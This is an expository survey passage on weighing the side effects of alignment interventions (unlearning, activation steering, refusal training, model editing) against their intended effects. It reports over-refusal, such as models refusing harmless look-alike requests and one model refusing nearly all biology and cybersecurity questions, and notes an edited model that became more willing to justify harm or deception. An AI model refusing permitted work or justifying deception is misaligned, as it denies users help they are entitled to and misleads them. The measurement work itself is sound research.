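# Normalizing side effects by intended effect size when comparing alignment interventions

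## The interventions, their intended effects and their side effects

An alignment intervention is a change to a trained language model, or to how it runs, that is meant to bring its behavior closer to what its developers want. A developer might remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, or train a model to refuse requests for help with crimes. These changes usually have side effects. Removing knowledge of dangerous pathogens may make the model worse at answering ordinary biology questions, and training it to refuse requests for help with crimes may make it refuse innocent requests too.

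Anyone choosing between two interventions therefore has to weigh how much of the intended change each one produced against how much else it changed. The choice is easy when one method does better on both. Often, though, the method that achieved more also did more damage. This may be only because the researchers ran it at a higher strength, which is adjustable in almost every method. Ranking by damage alone would then put the weakest run first. To correct for this, some researchers divide the damage by the size of the intended change.

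The intended effect, $E$, is the measured change in the behavior or knowledge that the developer set out to change. The side effect, $C$, is a measured change in anything else, and it counts as damage when it is for the worse. Strength is the setting that controls how strongly an intervention is applied. Running a method at one strength gives a pair of numbers, $(E, C)$, called an operating point. These terms refer to different things for different kinds of intervention.

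### Four families of intervention

Unlearning removes knowledge from a model through further training, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. The developer assembles a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which contains knowledge to keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the forget set's text less and less probable. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) explains that gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point, and that continued training can quickly degrade the model well beyond the forget set. A later method, negative preference optimization (NPO), shrinks its updates once the forget text has become much less likely than it was under the original model. Practical methods usually add a training term that protects performance on the retain set.

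The intended effect of unlearning is typically lower accuracy on questions about the target knowledge. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) measured this with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Its method, LOCUS, cut Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9%, so $E$ was 23.2 points. The paper measured side effects with general benchmarks, on which the model kept 95.8% of its original performance. Gradient ascent cut WMDP accuracy to a similar level, 39.8%, but the model kept only 87.4% of its original performance on the general benchmarks.

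Damage from unlearning is also uneven. In *PreUnlearn* (2026), it shrank with distance from the forget set for every pairing of model and algorithm tested, so a test of only distant topics will miss the worst damage. Most studies use the model before unlearning as the baseline, but *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) counts as collateral forgetting only the losses that retraining without the forget set would have avoided.

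Several settings control the strength of unlearning. *EvoMU* (2026) lists the learning rate (the size of each training update), a scaling factor on the forgetting term, the weight on the retain term and the number of passes through the data. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) followed several methods through training and found that forgetting improved at first, then general ability dropped suddenly, and finally the quality of the forgetting collapsed too. The same method can therefore look good or very bad depending on when the researcher stops training.

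Activation steering leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model runs. A language model passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers, and every layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe as the main channel of communication inside the network. Steering adds one more vector to it. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write the operation as

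$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,v$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at a chosen layer, $v$ is a direction of length one that goes with some behavior, $\bar{n}$ adjusts for the scale of that layer, and $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. The coefficient is the strength; at zero the model is unmodified. To find $v$, the researchers contrast the model's internal activity on prompts that express the behavior with its activity on prompts that suppress it.

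Ong and colleagues scored 67 behaviors while steering one at a time. They call the intended change in the steered behavior the self-effect, and the side effects on the other behaviors cross-effects. Steering one behavior significantly changed about 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. Other researchers also look for losses of ability. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, resistance to jailbreaks, social bias and truthfulness, and subtracts the steered model's score from the unsteered model's. The difference, $C$, is positive when steering damages the model and negative when it improves it. Some weak steering slightly improved the model in areas it was not meant to change.

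*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) measures side effects at several coefficients using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from the original ones. At coefficients of 10, 20, 25, 30 and 40, the divergence was 0.019, 0.076, 0.117, 0.170 and 0.303. A matched random vector produced a little over half as much at each setting, so a good part of the disturbance seems to come from adding any vector of that size.

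Refusal training also changes the weights, by training the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. The intended effect is a rise in the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The characteristic side effect is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, especially those that share a word or two with harmful ones, such as the software question "How to kill a python process". In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. Two of their three models came to refuse over 90% of harmful requests, but refusals of harmless look-alikes also passed 20%. Their explanation is that a training step on one prompt changes the response to another in proportion to how similarly the network processes the two, and it processes the look-alikes much as it does harmful requests.

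The strength of refusal training can be measured by the number of training steps or by the share of safety examples in the training data. Lu and colleagues found that both refusal rates rise with more training steps. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety examples and found that better safety generally came with more over-refusal. With one of its safety datasets, however, a larger share made the model less safe, so increasing the strength does not guarantee a larger intended effect.

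Differences in strength do not account for every difference in over-refusal, either. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on two versions of the same refusals, one with a stock apology followed by reasons and one with only the reasons. On one set of harmful requests, both models complied 2% of the time. On another, the model trained with the apology complied 2% of the time and the other 6%. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon, the model trained with the apology complied 39% of the time and the other 71%. The intended effects are close enough that the gap in side effects must mostly reflect the training data.

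Model editing rewrites individual facts. The feed-forward block in each layer works somewhat like a lookup table, in which one weight matrix detects a pattern and a second outputs the associated knowledge. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) makes a small change to one of these matrices so that the pattern for a given subject retrieves a new fact. The intended effect is the share of edited facts that the model now outputs as intended, and a side effect is any change in its outputs about other things. A single edit has no obvious strength setting, so the closest substitute is the number of edits.

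In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) applied just ten edits to Llama3-8B and compared its free-form answers before and after. The edited model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the USSR, and routinely presented entertainers as political figures. One of the edits had concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. The edited model was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional test of the same model's traits, based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no", showed almost no change. The value of $C$ therefore depends partly on the choice of test, and this holds for all four families.

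### The normalized side effect

The normalized side effect is the side effect divided by the intended effect:

$$R = \frac{C}{E}$$

The ratio $R = C/E$ is the amount of side effect per unit of wanted change, so lower is better. Some papers report the inverse, $E/C$, for which higher is better. When both quantities are positive, the two forms rank methods identically. Das and Roy don't report either ratio, but $R$ can be calculated from their figures. LOCUS reduced the model's general performance by 4.2% for 23.2 points of forgetting, so $R$ is about 0.18. Gradient ascent reduced it by 12.6% for 22.3 points, so $R$ is about 0.57.

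*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses a measure of nearly this form, called "collateral per effect". The numerator is the number of internal features that steering disturbed beyond a threshold. The denominator is the size of the change in the model's output scores, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because the denominator includes both intended and unintended changes in the output, it is only a proxy for the intended effect.

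### Other meanings of normalization

Researchers also use "normalized" for three different divisions, so readers should check what the divisor is in each paper.

One way to normalize is to divide by the strength of the intervention. For each pair of behaviors, Ong and colleagues fit a line that relates the score of one to the coefficient used to steer the other. Its slope is the side effect per unit of coefficient. They do not compare these slopes directly, because the effect of one unit depends on the model and the behavior. The largest coefficient that left the text intact was between 0.008 and 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behavior, and between 0.3 and 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. So they multiply each slope by the width of the usable range and report the total change. Unlike $E$, which measures the result of an intervention, strength is an input the researcher sets, and inputs such as a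 learning rate and a steering coefficient have no common unit.

Another method is to divide by the unmodified model's score. The 95.8% that Das and Roy report is calculated this way, as is the perplexity ratio in *ScopeSAE* (2026) and *PreUnlearn*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the ratio divides its value after the intervention by its value before, so 1 means no change. Dividing by the original score puts models with different starting points on one scale, but it doesn't account for how much the intervention achieved.

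Another way to normalize is to divide by the room left for improvement. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports the "fraction of available gain captured", which is a method's gain over a simpler baseline divided by the gain that the best available choices would have made. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) does something similar with test scores. Random guessing on a four-option test scores 25%, so the paper subtracts 25 points from the score and divides by the 75 points between guessing and a perfect score. By the same logic, LOCUS removed 23.2 of the 37.1 points by which Qwen3-8B had beaten chance, or about 63%.

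The results of these three divisions can be inputs to $R$, but none of them is $R$ itself. For example, the 0.18 above has a baseline-adjusted loss in its numerator, and using 63% for $E$ instead of 23.2 points would have given a different number for the same experiment.

### An invented example

Suppose that method A and method B both unlearn hazardous knowledge, and that each has been through one test.

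| | Target knowledge removed ($E$) | General ability lost ($C$) | $R = C/E$ | $E/C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 40 points | 8 points | 0.2 | 5 |
| Method B | 10 points | 1 point | 0.1 | 10 |

B does less raw damage than A, 1 point against 8, and has a better $R$ as well. But a developer who needs to remove 40 points of knowledge would have to run B at a higher strength. If B's damage grows in proportion to the knowledge it removes, removing 40 points will reduce ability by 4 points, and B is clearly the better method. If the damage grows with the square of the removal, removing four times as much knowledge does sixteen times the damage, so B reduces ability by 16 points, twice as much as A. B might also be unable to remove 40 points at any strength.

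The same uncertainty appears when A is applied more weakly. At 10 points of removal, A would lower ability by 2 points under proportional growth, which is worse than B, and by half a point under the square rule, which is better than B. The table doesn't show which rule applies, and the two methods may follow different rules.

Researchers can compare A and B in five ways. They can divide each side effect by the intended effect and compare the ratios. They can report the side effects alongside the intended effects, without dividing, and let the reader weigh them. They can make a matched comparison, setting the strengths so that both methods have the same intended effect or the same side effect; *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares steering directions this way, at a fixed KL divergence. They can run each method at many strengths and compare the trade-off curves,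 as Yang and colleagues do for steering. Or they can combine the two effects into a single score with stated weights, as in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, which subtracts collateral damage from forgetting and gives the two equal weight.

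## The case for dividing side effects by the intended effect

An intervention that does nothing has no side effects, so a ranking by side effects alone will always put it first. Such a ranking also favors weak runs. Yang and colleagues found that steering methods with an adjustable factor generally do more damage as they produce more of the target behavior. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, quadrupling the coefficient of one steering direction multiplied the KL divergence by sixteen. Two teams could test the same direction at those two settings and report side effects that differ sixteenfold.

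*CorrSteer* (2025) contains a milder example. It tested two variants of a steering method meant to raise the accuracy of Gemma-2 2B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On average, CorrSteer-S made 50 answers worse and 175 better, while CorrSteer-P made 131 worse and 570 better. CorrSteer-P did more total damage, but it improved more than three times as many answers and spoiled fewer for each one it improved (0.23, compared with 0.29 for CorrSteer-S). A developer who wants a more accurate model would probably choose CorrSteer-P, though the gap between the two ratios is small relative to the variation across runs.

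### Why the ratio might not depend on strength

Suppose that a method's intended effect and side effect both grow in proportion to its strength $s$, so that $E = as$ and $C = bs$ for some constants $a$ and $b$. Then

$$R = \frac{C}{E} = \frac{bs}{as} = \frac{b}{a}$$

and the strength cancels. Doubling it doubles both quantities and leaves $R$ where it was. In that case $R$ describes the method, whereas $C$ describes the method together with somebody's choice of setting.

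Neither quantity has to grow linearly with $s$, as long as the two stay proportional to each other. If $E = a\,g(s)$ and $C = b\,g(s)$ for any increasing function $g$, the ratio is still $b/a$. This is useful because a hundred training steps rarely have ten times the effect of ten steps. On a graph of $C$ against $E$, the method's results lie on a straight line through the origin with slope $R$. One run is then enough to find the line, and a developer can read off the side effect at whatever intended effect they need.

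For small interventions there is a mathematical reason to expect this. Nearly any smooth system responds to a small push in proportion to its size. Duan applies this to steering. Adding a direction $d$ with coefficient $\alpha$ to the residual stream $h$ changes the activity $\phi_j$ of a later feature, and the model's output scores $\ell$, by approximately

$$\Delta \phi_j \approx \alpha\,\nabla\phi_j(h)^{\top} d, \qquad \Delta \ell \approx \alpha\,J_\ell(h)\,d$$

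where $\nabla\phi_j$ and $J_\ell$ measure how sensitive the feature and the scores are to changes in $h$. Both expressions contain $\alpha$, so it disappears from their ratio. Duan offers this only as motivation, and the paper's own "collateral per effect" doesn't quite fit it, because its numerator is a count, which can stay flat for a while and then jump.

Duan also checked how well the measure holds up at different steering strengths. In GPT-2-small, Duan used a predictor to pick one group of features that should steer cleanly and another that should not. At a coefficient of 1, the clean group disturbed 3.49 features per unit of effect and the other group 4.01. The clean group also did better at 0.5, but its advantage faded at 2. In addition to dividing by effect, Duan chose groups with similar predicted effects and then compared their actual effects. In Llama-3.1-8B these were almost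 identical (12.82 and 12.85), so the clean group's lower ratio (0.209 against 0.281) must have come from fewer side effects. In Gemma-2-2B the actual effects differed slightly, and Duan warns that the difference in ratios may partly reflect effect size, which suggests that division does not fully remove its influence.

### A matrix of side effects

Ong and colleagues provide much more data on whether steering effects grow linearly, from Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 67 behaviors, they found the widest range of coefficients that left the text intact, meaning that no sampled response was too repetitive or had a perplexity more than 20% above normal. They then generated four responses to each of 96 prompts at each of five evenly spaced coefficients within that range, for a total of about 128,000 responses per model. The prompts covered six kinds of situation, including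 coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each response on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

For each prompt $p$, the researchers fitted a least-squares line to the scores. Its slope is

$$\hat\beta_{ijp} = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)\, s_{jp}}{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)^2}$$

where $i$ is the steered behavior, $j$ is the measured behavior, $s_{jp}$ is the score for $j$, and the sums run over all the coefficients and repeated responses. Averaging the slopes over the prompts gives one entry, $M_{ij}$, of what the paper calls the cross-effect matrix. The diagonal entry $M_{ii}$ is the self-effect, and the rest of row $i$ holds the side effects of steering behavior $i$.

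A direction counted as valid only if steering with it shifted the score of the steered behavior the right way, by a statistically significant amount, in at least one of the six situations, and never shifted it significantly the wrong way. Of the 67 directions, 52 passed in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviors showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, which occurred when steering the model to explain its policies more clearly also made it volunteer more unrequested suggestions. About 64% of the variation in the matrix followed a single pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse.

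Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual coefficient. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, by contrast, a random vector caused over half as much KL divergence as the real one. Random vectors apparently change the exact wording of a response a good deal without changing the behaviors that a judge looks for.

Ong and colleagues also tested whether straight lines were a fair summary. They used a lack-of-fit test, which compares how far the average scores stray from the line with how much repeated responses at the same coefficient vary. Among the significant side effects, they rejected a straight line in 12.1%, 19.5% and 23.4% of cases in the three models, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Allowing a curve typically explained only another 6 to 7.5 percentage points of the variation. They conclude that "curvature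 is real but small". This is good evidence for the proportional model at moderate strengths, but it doesn't show what happens at higher ones, because the calibration had excluded every coefficient that damaged the text.

The study, however, scales each slope by the width $w_i$ of the usable range and reports $\Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}$, without dividing by the intended effect. Suppose two directions each shift some other behavior by 0.25 points over their ranges, but the first shifts its own target by 1 point and the second by 0.3. Both have the same $\Delta_{ij}$, but the side effect is 25% of the intended effect for the first and 83% for the second.

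The matrix already contains what is needed to calculate $R$. Dividing each entry in a row by the self-effect in that row gives

$$R_{ij} = \frac{|w_i M_{ij}|}{|w_i M_{ii}|} = \frac{|M_{ij}|}{|M_{ii}|}$$

The width of the usable range cancels, so directions with very different ranges become comparable. Averaging $R_{ij}$ over all the other behaviors would give each direction a single score. The validity test also removes most of the directions whose self-effect is too close to zero to divide by.

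Ong and colleagues used a ratio of this kind to choose their prompts, keeping a set only if its self-effect in a trial run was at least 1.5 times the largest side effect. This means that no $R_{ij}$ could exceed about 0.67 in that run. They also used a "self-normalized" matrix, apparently of the kind above, to check whether similar steering directions have similar side effects. In Qwen2.5-7B, similarity explained about 19% of the variation in the original matrix and none in the normalized one. Dividing can therefore change a study's findings as well as its units, although noisy self-effects in the denominator might account for some of the drop in explained variation.

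### Published ratios

Other researchers have built the division into a named measure. *SteeringSafety* (2025) defines the ingredients for one, an effectiveness score for the steered behavior and an entanglement score for unintended changes elsewhere. The most direct example comes from image generation. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, edited pictures by changing the internal activity of a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. They wanted a measure that covered both the edit and its side effects, found none, and introduced the Editing Precision Ratio:

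$$\mathrm{EPR} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{non-target}} + \epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-8}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the average absolute change in a classifier's score for the target attribute, such as smiling, and $\Delta_{\text{non-target}}$ is the average absolute change across the other attributes. The constant $\epsilon$ is too small to visibly affect the result, so EPR is effectively $E/C$.

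*CASL* includes a real version of the intervention that does nothing, since it also scores faces that the model reconstructed without editing. Reconstruction preserved the person's identity far better than the smile edit did, with a similarity of 0.943 against 0.566, and changed the image less overall, but it added no smile. Its EPR was 0.68, against 4.47 for the edit, and it had the lowest EPR for smiling, big noses, youth and beards. One weakness of EPR is that it uses absolute changes, so an edit that made everyone frown could score as well as one that made everyone smile.

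Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-REFINE*, avoid this problem. They repeatedly adjusted a model that predicts people's ages from brain scans, aiming to bring its reasoning into line with published neuroscience. For each target they calculated how much of the gap between the model's current behavior and the ideal an update had closed. They averaged these figures and replaced any negative average with zero. If $q^+$ is the result and $C$ is the average change in everything the update did not target, then

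$$\text{targeted response specificity} = \frac{q^+}{q^+ + C + \epsilon}$$

This score lies between 0 and 1. When $q^+$ is positive and $\epsilon$ is negligible, it equals $1/(1+R)$, so it ranks individual updates exactly as $R$ does. A side effect as large as the intended effect gives 0.5, and one three times as large gives 0.25. The closely related "side effect ratio" in *CorrSteer* is the share of changed answers that got worse, or $R/(1+R)$, so lower is better. Both forms stay finite as the intended effect shrinks to zero, whereas $R$ grows without bound.

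The unchanged model in *XAI-REFINE* had no off-target change, the best possible raw result, but scored 0 for specificity. However, replacing negative values with zero can inflate scores. A control that used random targets moved the model slightly away from the real targets on average but still scored 0.19, because updates toward the real targets raised its score while updates away from them counted as zero.

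The ranking of methods can also depend on whether effects are averaged before or after dividing. Qiao and colleagues calculated specificity for each update and then averaged, which gave 0.251 for their full method and 0.242 for a cruder one that turned evidence straight into training objectives. Dividing the average effects instead gives about 0.16 for the full method and 0.18 for the cruder one. The full method's lead is too small to mean much, since it depends on this choice.

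### Earlier approaches in image editing and pharmacology

Researchers in image editing faced the problem of unequal strength some years ago. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, compared three ways of changing one attribute of a generated face. Their measure, attribute dependency, is

$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq t} \frac{\Delta l_i}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

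where $t$ is the target attribute, $\Delta l_i$ is the size of the change in a classifier's score for another attribute $i$, and $k$ is the number of other attributes. The divisor $\sigma(l_i)$ is the standard deviation of that score over a large set of generated images. It puts lipstick and gray hair on one scale, but it has nothing to do with the size of the intended change.

Wu and colleagues held the intended change fixed. For every image, they searched for the strength that moved the target score by a chosen amount, such as half a standard deviation, to within 5%. They measured all three methods on the same 3,000 images, and their own had the lowest attribute dependency for gender, gray hair and lipstick at every amount they tried. This is a matched comparison, but dividing by equal intended effects can't change the ranking, so attribute dependency and $R$ would rank the methods the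 same way. *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation* (2021) used the same procedure.

Pharmacologists have a still older answer, the therapeutic index. In its usual form,

$$\mathrm{TI} = \frac{TD_{50}}{ED_{50}}$$

where $ED_{50}$ is the dose that produces the desired effect in half of subjects, and $TD_{50}$ is the dose that is toxic to half. A high index means a wide margin between a useful dose and a harmful one. The harm can be behavioral. In *The Novel Positive Allosteric Modulator of the GABAB Receptor, KK-92A*, the researchers divided the dose that made rats sluggish by the dose that made them work less for alcohol, and got 8.64.

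The index separates a drug's selectivity from its potency. *Ester Hydrolysis Differentially Reduces Aconitine-Induced Anti-hypersensitivity and Acute Neurotoxicity* compares two related painkilling compounds in rats. Aconitine works at about a hundredth of the dose of benzoylaconine, but its index for paralysis is only 10, while benzoylaconine's is 56. Likewise, a steering direction that works at a coefficient of 0.01 is more potent than one that needs 0.5, but not necessarily more or less selective.

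Despite the resemblance, the therapeutic index and $R$ are different ratios. The index compares two doses, each of which produces a fixed effect, while $R$ compares two effects of a single dose. They agree under proportional growth. If $E = as$ and $C = bs$, a benefit of $E^*$ takes a dose of $E^*/a$ and a harm of $C^*$ takes a dose of $C^*/b$, so

$$\mathrm{TI} = \frac{C^*/b}{E^*/a} = \frac{C^*}{E^*}\cdot\frac{1}{R}$$

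and a drug with a lower $R$ has a higher index.

But drug effects usually level off at high doses. *Ferroptosis, mitochondrial stress and redox imbalance* models benefit and harm with the standard S-shaped curve, $\text{effect} = E_{\max}\,s^n/(EC_{50}^n + s^n)$, where $EC_{50}$ is the exposure that gives half the maximum effect. In the simplest case, $n = 1$ and the two maximums are equal. If harm reaches half its maximum at ten times the exposure that benefit does, the index is 10 at any dose. But $R$ rises from about 0.10 at very low doses to 0.18 at the dose that gives half the maximum benefit, and to 0.55 at ten times that dose.

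The index is therefore independent of strength, as advocates of $R$ want, and it doesn't require proportional growth. However, researchers must test many doses to calculate it, whereas $R$ needs only a single run. A steering version would need a tolerable level of harm and a required level of benefit. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* uses a KL divergence of 0.1 as a threshold, which its steering direction exceeded at a coefficient between 20 and 25. Dividing that coefficient by the smallest one that achieves the required benefit would give the index. If the result were close to 1 or below it, no coefficient would deliver the benefit while staying comfortably below the harm threshold.

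## The case for reporting side effects undivided

Users bear the whole side effect, $C$, not the side effect per unit of improvement. If refusal training makes a model refuse one more harmless request in every hundred, users lose the same number of answers whether the training nearly eliminated harmful answers or barely reduced them.

Reporting $C$ next to $E$ loses no information, because readers can calculate $R$ from them, but they can't recover $C$ and $E$ from $R$ alone. An $R$ of 0.1 could describe a method that reduces harmful compliance (the share of harmful requests that a model helps with) by 40 points and increases over-refusal by 4 points, or one that reduces harmful compliance by 0.1 points and increases over-refusal by 0.01 points.

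### A million requests a day

Suppose a chatbot receives one million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. It complies with 10% of the harmful requests, so it gives 100 harmful answers a day. Its developer can choose between two kinds of refusal training.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 10% → 2% | 10% → 9.5% |
| Added over-refusal | 1 point | 0.05 points |
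| $R = C/E$ | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Harmful answers prevented per day | 80 | 5 |
| Extra harmless requests refused per day | 9,990 | about 500 |

B has the better ratio, but it prevents only 5 of the 100 harmful answers. A prevents most of the 100 but causes nearly 10,000 wrongful refusals a day. Whether preventing those harmful answers justifies that many refusals depends on facts that $R$ does not include.

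One is the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. Over-refusal is a percentage of harmless requests and harmful compliance is a percentage of harmful ones, so dividing one by the other does not give a ratio of people affected. If a share $p$ of requests is harmful, then

$$\frac{\text{harmless requests refused}}{\text{harmful answers prevented}} = R \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

At $p = 0.001$ the multiplier is 999, so A refuses about 125 harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents, and B refuses about 100. If 10% of requests were harmful, the multiplier would be 9, and A would refuse only about 1.1 harmless requests for each harmful answer prevented. The base rate multiplies both ratios by the same number, so it never changes which method has the lower $R$, but it can determine whether either method is worth using.

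The base rate can also differ between groups of users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A larger share of these users' requests is probably harmful, so the same rise in over-refusal would improve safety more among them than among other users.

The required level of safety also matters. Suppose the developer will not release a model that complies with more than 3% of harmful requests. A meets this limit and B does not. The developer may also limit over-refusal, and A could fail that limit if the model already refused many harmless requests before training. These limits apply to final levels, whereas $R$ is calculated from changes.

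The best choice also depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with a wrongful refusal. Suppose one harmful answer is as bad as $k$ wrongful refusals. A is better than doing nothing if $k$ is above about 125, and B is better than doing nothing if $k$ is above about 100. Moving from B to A prevents 75 more harmful answers but adds about 9,490 refusals, so A is better than B if $k$ is above about 127. B is therefore the best of the three options only if $k$ is between about 100 and 127. A developer who considers a harmful answer a thousand times worse than a refusal should choose A, and one who considers it ten times worse should choose neither.

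### What developers publish

AI companies report their safety tests in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. The main cards of 2026 report the two errors separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has one table for harmful requests and another for harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Both sets of requests span 16 policy areas and seven languages.

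Each table gives results with and without the system prompt used on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. A system prompt is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's message. This one includes safety instructions, so it can be treated as an intervention. Anthropic doesn't calculate a ratio for it, but readers can do so from the published rates.

| Model | Harmful compliance, without → with prompt | Over-refusal, without → with prompt | $R$ |
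|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% → 0.47% | 0% → 0.34% | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% → 1.46% | 0.09% → 0.47% | 0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% → 0.46% | 0.01% → 0.59% | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% → 0.80% | 0.59% → 1.54% | 0.38 |

With the prompt, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 are equally safe on this test, but Fable 5.1's ratio is better by a factor of three. Part of this gap is a real advantage, because the prompt caused fewer wrongful refusals in Fable 5.1. The rest arises because Fable 5.1 gave more harmful answers without the prompt, so the prompt could prevent more of them. Opus 5 with the prompt still complied with about three times as many harmful requests as Fable 5, which someone choosing a model for the public would want to know. Yet its ratio $R$ is slightly better than Fable 5's, although the difference is within the margin of error.

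The raw rates are flawed too, because they count every harmful answer equally. Without the prompt, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 mostly on questions about illegal drugs. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but gave specific advice on making an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and counted many such answers as harmful even when they discouraged drug use. Few people would give these answers the same $k$ as instructions for a weapon.

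Anthropic's other cards from 2026 follow the same practice. In the card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cybersecurity-related coding tests, but also refused legitimate requests more often. Anthropic called the results "more mixed" and didn't combine them into a verdict.

OpenAI plots how often each model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones, and describes GPT-6 Astra as a Pareto improvement on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. A Pareto improvement is better on at least one measure and no worse on the other, so readers can compare the models without dividing one measure by the other or deciding how much weight each deserves.

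OpenAI also warns that it built its safety tests from difficult conversations, so their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A 1-point rise on a test full of borderline requests would probably mean far fewer than 9,990 extra refusals among 999,000 everyday requests.

### Uneven damage

A side effect can be rare overall but common for some users. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes high refusal rates in outside tests. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test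 of long tasks, the model refused about 35% of the tasks. The 5% average is almost irrelevant to a biologist. However, a user who gets a weaker model's answer loses less than one who gets no answer, and a simple count of blocked requests misses that difference.

Businesses can face the same problem. *SafeConstellations* (Maskey, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) found that models refuse text with harmful content even when the task is harmless, such as translating the text or classifying its sentiment. An application that sends thousands of requests through one template may therefore get the same refusal repeatedly.

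When side effects fall unevenly, researchers can report over-refusal separately for each group or subject. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) did this for 21 open-weight models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those about Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to engage with a user who had written about being proud to be Jewish. Dividing these rates by one overall intended effect would add nothing to the comparison between groups.

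### Evidence from over-refusal benchmarks

Several benchmarks measure only one of the two errors. As Al Hasan and Biswas point out, studies using XSTest and OR-Bench measure refusals of harmless requests that look risky, but not harmful compliance. HarmBench measures unsafe answers but not wrongful refusals. A model could therefore get a perfect score on HarmBench by refusing everything, or a perfect score for over-refusal by refusing nothing.

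Al Hasan and Biswas therefore measured both errors in every model. Across the 21 models, the correlation between them was −0.032, so knowing one rate barely helps predict the other. On OR-Bench, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless requests but complied with 29.71% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both, at 0.80% and 0.16%. These results are compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that both refusal rates rise as refusal training continues, because training can involve a trade-off for each model even if some developers manage it much better than others.

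No one could calculate $R$ from this audit, because it contains no measurements from before the models' safety training. Outside evaluators usually lack these measurements because they can test the model that a company released but not the version that the company started from.

The audit also suggests a statistical reason to leave over-refusal undivided. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models judge the responses. The judges' measurements of over-refusal were very similar, but their measurements of harmful compliance differed substantially. Dividing over-refusal by the change in harmful compliance would therefore make a fairly reliable number unreliable.

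Separate rates are also useful for comparing training methods. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests before combining them in a single score. R2D, one of the methods tested, led models to refuse harmful requests at a high rate, but often with a large increase in refusals of harmless ones.

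### Steering against over-refusal

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied an intervention in the opposite direction, using activation steering to make models refuse fewer harmless requests. The intended effect here is the fall in over-refusal, and any increase in compliance with harmful requests is a side effect.

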